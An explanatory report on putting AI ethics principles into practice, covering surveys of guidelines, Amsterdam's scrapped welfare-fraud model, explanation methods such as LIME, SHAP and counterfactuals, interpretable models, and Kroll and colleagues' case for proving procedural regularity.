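# Explainability and algorithmic accountability as ways to put AI ethics into practice

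## What AI ethics principles ask for and why they are hard to apply

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should design, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have published hundreds of documents listing principles for the field, most often transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Few people reject these principles, but acting on them has proved much harder. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between what the guidelines require and what organisations do when they build and use AI. Two remedies are often proposed, explainability, which means making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, and accountability, which means making the people who build and use the systems answer for them.

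Amsterdam's welfare department struggled to put fairness into practice, despite its efforts, when it sought a model that would detect welfare fraud without treating any group of applicants unfairly. The model, Smart Check, was trained on historical data and used 15 data points to select applications for further investigation. An employee then checked each one. In the public register of algorithms on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, the city listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and described an analysis of bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics.

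Early tests gave biased results, so the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a project summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which investigated the case together, wrote for the Pulitzer Center that officials had followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money, but the system was still not fair and effective in the pilot. Journalists also tested a model that Rotterdam had used. It gave some of its highest risk scores to non-Dutch mothers with money troubles, and the scores rose further if they were young and spoke little Dutch (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025).

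Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 100 of the men's applications and 50 of the women's need investigation. A perfect model flags exactly those 150, so no one is investigated needlessly, but it flags men at twice the rate of women. To equalise the rates, an official would have to flag 50 women whose applications are in order or let through 50 of the men's applications that need investigation. Either model could be called fair, so a department that has adopted a fairness principle still has to choose between them.

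### What the guidelines contain

The standard survey of AI ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is now several years old. It covers 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 22.6% and government agencies 21.4%. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

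| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the writers of the guidelines differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, investments, possible impact |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to aim at unbiased outputs, a right to appeal, or fair access to the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Which harms matter: discrimination, lost privacy, bodily injury, lost skills |
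| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers: developers, designers, institutions, industry or even the AI itself |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical protection, on research and public awareness, or on regulation |

The documents appear to agree in the left-hand columns but not in the right-hand one. Jobin and colleagues found that they diverged on how to interpret each principle, why it matters, which issues and actors it covers, and how to carry it out. The counts also depend partly on how terms were grouped, since "transparency" included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, which are different things to ask of a welfare office. The disagreement about how to achieve transparency matters for the rest of this report. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private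 sector.

Many more documents have appeared since. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the total at over 600, including policy recommendations and strategy reports. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, covers 200 documents from 37 countries and finds 17 principles, with transparency again the most cited. About 96% of the documents set out norms, but only 2% offered practical tools for implementing them. More than half (56%) only made recommendations, and just 4.5% proposed legally binding rules. Even governments, which can make rules binding, proposed such rules in only 18.7% of their documents.

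Corrêa and colleagues also present two definitions of transparency. One framework calls for audits and for a right of individuals to know a system's purpose, function, limits and impact. A practical guide from another body would let people "look under the hood" and receive explanations suited to their role, such as regulator, data scientist or consumer. The guide doesn't mention audits or rights, so a company could follow it fully without giving a rejected applicant any right to enforce.

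### Why the principles do not settle conduct

The principles are abstract, and they also conflict with each other. Jobin and colleagues note that developers need larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias from a model, while respect for privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data. Amsterdam's officials could hardly have checked for bias by country of birth without handling data on country of birth. The guidelines don't make clear which principle should take priority, who should enforce the result or how an organisation would show that it had complied.

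Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, develops these complaints by comparing AI development with medicine. The lists of AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles influence what doctors and hospitals do, but Mittelstadt argues that they work because of supporting conditions that AI development lacks.

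Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people their models score are usually not even customers. Doctors also inherit detailed norms, which their profession has revised after its own disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the medical atrocities of Nazi Germany, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. The codes of the two big computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical by comparison. Developers also may never learn how their design choices affected people.

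Medicine has proven ways of turning a principle into a rule for a particular case, through ethics committees, licensing boards and accumulated precedent. In AI, somebody still has to turn "be fair" into a norm such as "do not wrongly flag women more often than men", and then into a number that the model must reach in testing. Mittelstadt points out that each step is a new moral decision that needs its own justification, so agreement on the principle does not justify the number. This seems the strongest part of the argument, since it would hold even if every developer meant well. A negligent doctor can also lose the licence to practise and be sued by patients, whereas a member expelled from the ACM may carry on working as before.

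Hospitals and drug companies also have budgets and investors, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests, and that AI as a whole has no comparable framework. Amsterdam's case fits this explanation less well. The city had no shareholders, had a public duty to its applicants, and went well beyond stating a principle by measuring specific kinds of bias, yet its model still failed. So part of the gap between principle and practice is technical, and better institutions would not necessarily have produced a fair model. The city's institutions may still be what stopped an unfair one, because officials had a test that the model could fail and the authority to drop it.

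Elizabeth Seger, cited by Corrêa and colleagues, argues that principles give debates about regulation a starting point and bring cultural context into the writing of new rules. This view is compatible with most of Mittelstadt's proposals, which include binding accountability structures, independent ethical audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and an ethics of organisations as well as of individual professionals.

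### What developers do with principles

Researchers can test whether a code of ethics changes developers' choices. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and they read a short version with a link to the full text. The rest were told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then read 11 short scenarios about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum. For each scenario, they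 chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could either copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. When nearly everyone already gives the same answer, a code can change little. On the scenario about collecting user data, 28% of the students with the code chose the first option, against 44% of those without it, and the professionals differed in the same direction, 31% against 39%. With groups this small, differences of that size could easily be chance, but the study could just as easily have missed a real effect. McNamara and colleagues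 acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. The control group had heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general message about ethics. It also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. The results suggest only that giving developers a code has no large effect on their stated choices. This agrees with a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

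A suggestive side result concerns the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers had programmed diesel cars to detect an official test and pollute less during it. None of the 19 was willing to write test-evading software in a similar scenario, while the other students were more willing (p = 0.013). The comparison was not randomized, so students who follow such news may differ from the rest in other ways.

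*Situated Accountability* (Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann, 2021) reports a study of working AI developers. Henriksen followed a Scandinavian company of about 30 people that built AI for public healthcare, from late 2018 until early 2020. She was there day to day for about six months and conducted more than 20 formal interviews. The company encountered ethical principles, certification standards and explanation methods, three instruments that policymakers hope will make AI responsible.

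The principles annoyed the developers. They took it for granted that no health service would buy from a firm it could not trust, and they had built a logging system on their own initiative to make their development process traceable. They wanted guidance on how to act well in their line of work, and the director complained that "a philosopher raises one hundred questions but has no answers." They also suspected that the European Commission's expert group had issued ethics guidelines to cover for slow legislation.

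Certification interested them far more, because it had commercial value. ISO 13485 was a condition for selling medical devices in Europe, while ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, was optional but prestigious. Yet managers treated the preparation as something to finish so that staff could get back to work. The director could find no European guidance on applying the medical standard to AI and used American papers instead. The director also thought that the auditors for the security standard did not understand a product whose data kept changing. Henriksen and colleagues warn that experiences like these push firms towards complying only on paper.

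The firm also became less hopeful about explanation methods. It had planned to show clinicians why its neural network made a given prediction. Observation in clinics suggested that the extra information would take up the time the AI was meant to save. The explanations also described how the model represented a patient, which could leave out things a physician needed. If pulse and blood pressure always moved together in the data, the model might use one and not the other, and the explanation would then present the unused one as unimportant. The developers used the methods to debug their own models instead. They also moved from decision support to automating small steps, such as ordering the tests for a likely diagnosis, and saw less need to explain those.

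This is one company, and its staff were judging rules that cost them money. But Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, describe a similar problem from their own research with doctors. They argue that explanation tools mostly serve the engineers who make them, although the ethical case for the tools is that they help everyone else. When they showed neurosurgeons brain scans with coloured patches over the regions that had influenced a model's tumour grading, the surgeons struggled to say what the patches meant. Jin and colleagues list three obstacles to applying AI ethics: principles are remote from concrete work; ethics is usually used to repair a finished system and seldom as a reason not to build it; and some organisations display ethics for the sake of reputation or to escape regulation. They attribute all three to an imbalance of power between those who build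 AI and those who live with it. Their cases illustrate this claim more than they test it, and cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that the gap between principles and practice was still a concern in late 2025.

### Transparency, explainability, accountability

Much of the confusion in the guidelines comes from treating these three words as synonyms. Transparency means that information about a system, its data, its makers and its use is available to someone who can use that information. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, favour a broad definition like this one, which covers the whole system in its social and legal setting.

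Explainability is a narrower concept that concerns whether people can understand a model's outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for presenting those outputs in an understandable form.

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor or the public. The forum can pass judgement and impose consequences. Henriksen and colleagues take this definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration.

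Amsterdam's entry in the public register provided transparency, and telling an applicant which of the 15 data points had raised her score would have provided an explanation. Neither is enough to hold an official accountable. That requires a body with the power to question the decision and overturn it.

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced a result. Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that Larsson and Heintz, as well as Henriksen and colleagues, draw on. Owners may keep a system secret, for instance to protect a trade secret. People may lack the skill to read code or data that they are free to inspect. And a model that has learned from data may be so large and complex that even experts cannot break it into meaningful parts. Disclosure reduces secrecy but does not help people who cannot understand what is disclosed. Methods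 for explaining complex models are of little use to someone if the owner denies them access to the model.

### Four positions and four questions

Researchers who favour explanation see the complexity of models as the main obstacle and want systems to give understandable reasons for their outputs. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, focuses on how organisations behave. Kroll and colleagues have argued that an organisation can prove it applied announced rules consistently without disclosing everything. Kroll has separately argued that good design records let outsiders trace a system's behaviour to the choices and people behind it. Larsson and Heintz think that explaining models leaves out too much, including trade secrets, the public's understanding of data and the markets for personal data. Writers in Bovens's tradition emphasise the forum, meaning those who can demand answers and impose consequences,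 because information changes little without them.

These positions depend partly on factual questions. Do explanations describe what the model did, or only give a plausible account of it? Do they improve the decisions of the caseworkers, doctors or lenders who have the final say? Do they help the people affected contest a decision or get a better result next time? And do audits, assessments and disclosure change what organisations do?

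## The case for explanation: how a model's decisions are explained

Supporters of explanation argue that it shows developers where to look when they apply a principle such as fairness, which the principle alone does not. They say an explanation identifies the facts about a person that affected a model's output, so someone can check whether those facts should have counted. Developers can use an explanation to find faults, and applicants can use it to challenge a refusal. It may also give officials who act on a model's advice the knowledge they need to take responsibility for the result.

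Finding faults is the easiest of these uses to demonstrate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a model that sorted internet discussion messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on its test messages. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages, but only 88.6% on the original test. Test accuracy alone would therefore have led people to choose the wrong model. After comparing explanations, people with no training in machine learning could usually choose the better one.

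Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without the explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

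Developers benefit most from explanations of a model's decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of the field, cites a survey in which Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. The healthcare company that Henriksen and colleagues studied ended up doing the same.

People affected by a decision need explanations for other purposes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result. Some challenges require only access to the data. A loan applicant who sees that her file records a default she never had can ask the lender to correct it. But people can also accept all the facts behind a decision and dispute what the decision-maker concluded from them. Buijsman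 (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that this kind of challenge requires an explanation, for which no other information is a good substitute, because people cannot respond to the decision-maker's reasoning without knowing what it was.

### Responsibility and the person who decides

The most developed philosophical argument for explanation concerns the person who makes the final decision. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black woman, April, because of her race and gender. Herbert is plainly to blame. If a fully automated system instead ranks April last for the same reason, she suffers the same wrong, but no person has rejected her, and there may be nobody she can rightly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

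Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing this gap. First, a person who expects blame for a bad decision has an incentive to take care. Second, April should be able to demand an apology and amends from someone. Like the victim of a storm, she has nobody to blame, but many people built and used the system that harmed her, and that seems to affect what justice requires.

Developers often deserve blame when a system fails, but Baum and colleagues think that blaming them will not close every responsibility gap. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to single anyone out. The developers may have had no way to foresee the unusual combination of facts that produced a biased result. They may even have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong, even though it still fails in rare cases. Baum and colleagues therefore want the system only to make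 recommendations and a person to make the final decision.

That person must also meet what philosophers call the epistemic condition. People are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows an accredited system with a hidden bias, he knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. An explanation showing that her college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily might lead him to notice that her college is historically Black and her neighbourhood mostly Black.

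Herbert is in a worse position when the system disagrees with him. Suppose he has put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, such as applicants with her mix of qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so any decision he makes is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when it agrees with the human's judgment, and that the human cannot use it when it disagrees.

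This dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Agreement from a good system can reasonably make a person more confident, and a good track record can settle a disagreement. Baum and colleagues accept the point about track records but reply that one is hard to establish in a task like hiring. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes between decisions that can be checked and those that can't. A biopsy can show whether a model was right to call a mole cancerous, but no test can show that someone was the best candidate, since a rejected applicant might have done better. The responsibility argument is therefore much stronger for hiring than for diagnosing moles.

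Robbins nevertheless rejects explanation as an ethical remedy. When nobody can check a model's result, people need to judge the reasons for it. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training, supplies those reasons only if it describes the model correctly. Robbins doubts that anyone can confirm this for a complex model and compares the explanation to a translation from a language that only the translator can read. On this view, an unexpected feature in an explanation may give cancer researchers something to test, but it can't justify firing an employee.

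The kind of explanation also matters. Suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system reports that it would have recommended her without the bribe. Herbert still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against April's character or only stopped giving her credit for the degree. He might accept only one of these. Baum and colleagues therefore want systems to give reasons, with their weights, and to indicate which facts cancel or strengthen others. They offer no working method for this, but suggest starting with a simpler model that imitates the system. They also accept that some decisions are too quick for explanations, as in driving, or too trivial, as in recommending films.

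*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) suggests that people may come to blame a system that explains itself, which would hide its developers' responsibility. Blaming Herbert could have the same effect, because he is easy to identify and had no part in designing the system. Baum and colleagues accept that companies share the responsibility if they could and should have done more, but an employer could easily adopt the part of the proposal that blames Herbert and ignore the rest.

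### Whether accuracy is enough

Several philosophers think that an accurate system needs no explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that doctors have given paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of clinical trials and the bodies that oversee them. In an argument that Buijsman discusses, Alex London says that a hospital that chooses an explainable test over a more accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed.

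Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people sometimes ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, participants were no better at spotting deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time than they were alone. Organisations also need to correct a system's mistakes over time, which is harder if they don't know why it made them. So someone who cares only about results still has a reason to want explanations, provided that the explanations help. Buijsman admits that the common explanation methods have mostly failed to improve decisions in experiments, and attributes this to the methods themselves, which don't seem to give people any real understanding of the model. A few studies of explanations designed for a particular task had better results, which is encouraging but only weak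 support for a general requirement to explain decisions.

Buijsman proposes that organisations use opaque models in a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without explaining the model. This does not depend on better explanation methods. One sepsis system suggests which tests to run next, and the doctor makes a diagnosis from the results. At a health insurer, a model approves straightforward claims and an employee examines all the others without its help, so every rejected claimant can ask a person for reasons. A welfare office could do the same, but a model that selects people for investigation would be harder to use this way, because being selected is itself a burden.

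Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people are owed a justification rather than an explanation. If a model places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the placement should be judged by whether good reasons support it, such as the patient's need, the chance of surviving surgery and the claims of others, and not by how the model calculated it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, similarly argues that the decision needs explaining, not the process behind it. The catch in the title is that anyone who could list the acceptable considerations in advance would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that a law school might know that only college grades and an entrance exam should count, and still use a model to find the best way to combine them.

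A perfectly explained decision can be unjust, but a justification for the queue as a whole would not reveal that Tom's file contained a mistake or that the model had used something outside the official criteria. Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair allocation rule that lowers a patient's chances if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a rule may reduce trust in it, but it also shows why Tom would want to see the rule.

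### How the explanations are made

Three widely used post-hoc methods explain a model's decisions in different ways. LIME approximates the model near one case, Shapley values divide the output among the inputs, and a counterfactual search looks for a change to the inputs that would alter the result.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain how a model classified a message, the program takes these steps:

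1. It describes the message in terms that people can read, as a list of words, each either present (1) or absent (0).
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original message.
5. It picks a small number of words, at most ten in many of the experiments, and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, so that each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

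The last step looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the message, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is that copy's list of ones and zeros. $d$ is the distance between the message and the copy, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The amounts in $g$ are the explanation. For a photograph, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

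The result is local, meaning it holds only near the case in question. A straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not along its whole length, so explanations for two applicants to the same lender may give income different weights. If the model curves sharply even near the case, no linear model will fit well. The readable terms can also fail to capture what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain.

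Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain or cost among the players. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, the ride costs 15 dollars, and adding Alice costs 5 more. Alice's share is the average of the costs she adds in the two orders, 10 and 5, or 7.50 dollars. Bob's is the average of 10 and 15, or 12.50 dollars. The two shares add up to the full fare of 20 dollars.

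Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players and the output is what they divide. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. A model with 15 inputs, the number Amsterdam's used, has 32,768 groups of inputs, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME will produce Shapley values if it weights its altered copies in one particular way.

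"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", the paper that introduced SHAP, proves that among methods that explain an output by adding up contributions, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The contributions and a starting value add up exactly to the output. A missing input gets no credit. If a model changes so that an input matters more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its credit doesn't fall. This is a strong result, but it applies only after somebody has decided how to treat unknown inputs. SHAP starts from the model's average output and fills in unknown inputs with likely values based on the data. A different starting point gives different Shapley values, and the proof doesn't show which starting point to use.

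A counterfactual explanation leaves the workings of the model aside. Wachter and colleagues' example is a loan applicant who is told that she was refused because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant $x'$ who is as close as possible to the real one, $x$, but gets the desired output $y'$:

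$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises changing the applicant's data. The program starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the total, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. A search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the program searches from several starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

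The explanation depends on which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple distance measure and race restricted to its two recorded values, one student would have had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. This change counted as small because grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores. When the researchers divided each change by how much that input typically varies between students, the earlier grades stayed the same and most of the students needed only a different exam score.

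For the two Black students in the example, the answer also included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' answers didn't include race, but race may still have affected their predictions, since a counterfactual contains only some of the facts on which an output depends. An auditor who relied on the white students' explanations would have missed the model's dependence on race.

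### One refusal, several correct explanations

Even with a very simple model, these methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Suppose that a lender uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 30 + 20I + 10H + 20IH - 30D$$

where $I$ is 1 for an applicant with a steady income, $H$ is 1 for a long credit history, and $D$ is 1 for a recent default. Otherwise each is 0. The term $20IH$ is a bonus for having both income and history. The lender approves loans at 50 points. An applicant with a recent default and neither of the other two scores 30 − 30 = 0, and the lender refuses her.

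Someone with no default who is otherwise the same as her scores 30. Since only the default differs, it accounts for her whole shortfall of 30.

She can also be compared with an ideal applicant, who has a steady income, a long history and no default, and scores 80. The default lowers the score by 30 points in any order. Losing the income lowers it by 40 if the history is still there, because the bonus is lost too, but by only 20 if the history has already gone, an average of 30. Losing the history lowers it by either 30 or 10, an average of 20. SHAP usually starts from the average output, which gives a third answer. The last row of the table assumes that half of all applicants have each characteristic, independently of the others.

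| Comparison | Score of comparison | Steady income | Credit history | Recent default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same applicant without the default | 30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Ideal applicant | 80 | −30 | −20 | −30 |
| Average applicant | 35 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −15 |

Each row adds up to the difference between the comparison score and her score of 0.

A counterfactual search gives two more answers, each requiring two changes. She would reach 50 by gaining income and history, or by gaining income and clearing the default. Gaining history and clearing the default would bring her only to 40. No single change is enough, since income alone would bring her to 20, history alone to 10, and clearing the default alone to 30.

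These explanations are all correct, but they would lead her to do different things. If the lender's letter gave the default as the reason, she might spend months clearing it and still score only 30. That explanation gives no weight to income, yet no applicant can get a loan from this lender without a steady income. The best advice also depends on facts outside the formula. If the default is a clerical error, she should contest it and look for steady work. If it is real, she may do better to build up a history.

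LIME could also mislead her if it gave weight only to applicants who differ from her in one respect. None of those applicants has both the income and the history, so the fit would miss the bonus for having both. It would assign 20 points to income and 10 to history, which would suggest that the two together bring her to 30 and another refusal, although they would actually bring her to 50.

If a rule required only that an explanation be correct, the lender could therefore choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which here would mean telling the applicant about both routes. That would serve her better than any row of the table. The lender should also state the comparison behind any figures it gives her.

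### Models that need no separate explanation

This lender could also publish its formula. Its three inputs have only eight possible combinations, so anyone could work out all the scores. A model that people can follow directly like this is called interpretable. Robbins gives another example, a set of rules that approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. A rejected applicant can see exactly which conditions she didn't meet.

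Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions and stop trying to explain complex ones, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices. An explanation of a black box comes from a second, simpler procedure that approximates the model and may be wrong about it. A model that is simple enough to read doesn't need this approximation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that Rudin also proposed a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the review, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

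Buijsman cites four studies that looked for a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy and found no clear one, so a lender or a welfare office should not make the usual assumption that simple models are less accurate. Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions where these work, but object that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very difficult to find, and sometimes there may be none. Finding one is more likely when a few facts can summarise the data, as they often can for loans, and less likely for scans, genetic data or free text.

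Searching for a simple model also costs money. A company that sells a secret scoring model would lose the secret by publishing it, and applicants might learn to game it. These drawbacks are real, but they fall on the organisation, whereas an unexplained mistake harms the applicant. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the organisation, as Rudin does. But the proof she requires is too demanding, since hardly anyone could show that no simple model exists. A duty to search seriously and publish the results would be easier to meet and to enforce.

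Large language models, which generate text and can read almost any document, have made Rudin's choice harder. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that organisations in many fields no longer choose between an interpretable model and a black box, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but not letting it make the decision. For a benefits claim, experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts and how the probability of each depends on the others. The language model would read the claimant's documents and suggest values for employment, income, residency and contributions. The network would calculate eligibility and send back any values that were inconsistent with each other. A claimant could then dispute a particular fact or link in the diagram.

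This design has not yet been tested, and Leonelli says the step from documents to values remains unsolved. If the language model misread a payslip and the wrong figure was consistent with the rest of the file, the network would not detect the error. The claimant would at least see the figure and could correct it without knowing why the model had misread the page.

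## The case for proof: Kroll and colleagues on accountable algorithms

An applicant may understand why a lender's model refused her and still doubt that the lender used the same model for everyone else. Publishing the model would not remove her doubt, because she could not tell whether it was the one that had scored her. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that organisations should prove that they follow fixed rules, and described how to do so while keeping the rules secret.

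Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They were responding to a view they considered dominant among legal scholars, that transparency, which in its simplest form means publishing the code, would make automated decisions accountable. Disclosure is often unnecessary because computer science offers other ways to check how an organisation reached a decision, and it is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. The Heartbleed security flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. The code of a machine-learning system reveals even less, because it contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides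 cases comes from the data.

### Where disclosure and audits fall short

Kroll and colleagues give four reasons why transparency alone cannot make decisions accountable. One is that some secrecy is legitimate because it protects trade secrets, stops tax evaders from learning which signs to avoid showing, and keeps other people's finances private. The researchers recognise that evasion is less of a concern for facts that people cannot easily change. Few borrowers can raise their annual income to get a better score from a model, so a lender that hides how much weight it gives income needs some other justification.

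Another reason is that testing can cover only a tiny part of what a program might do. A form with 60 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion billion possible sets of answers, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need over 36,000 years to finish. The mathematician H. G. Rice also proved in 1953 that, trivial cases aside, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property. Engineers can still prove things about individual programs, most easily when they have written them with proof in mind, so Kroll and colleagues want organisations to plan for review from the start.

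Randomness creates a different problem. Suppose officials distribute a scarce benefit by lottery, using a program that takes random numbers from the computer it runs on. Every run gives a different result, so nobody can repeat the draw to check it. The officials could rerun the program until a friend won, then publish the code and that result, and outsiders would see nothing wrong.

Systems also change, so a published version may be out of date before anyone has studied it. Engineers at search companies regularly revise their rankings, and some models adjust themselves after every case. Even an officially approved version may not be the one in use. Kroll and colleagues note that in many US elections, officials have run updated, uncertified software on voting machines instead of the certified version.

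Auditors can avoid some of these problems by treating a system as a black box, which means feeding it inputs and recording the outputs without looking inside. Kroll and colleagues call this the least powerful way to examine software. They cite a study which found that changing a user's gender changed the online advertisements the user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. The study's researchers could not identify what in the system caused the difference or tell whether it would appear beyond the data they had collected.

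### What an organisation should prove

The property that Kroll and colleagues want organisations to prove is procedural regularity, meaning that they made their decisions under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently in each case. An organisation can "announce" a secret rule by publishing a sealed version of it. Procedural regularity has four parts:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
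- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases it would decide.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random input.

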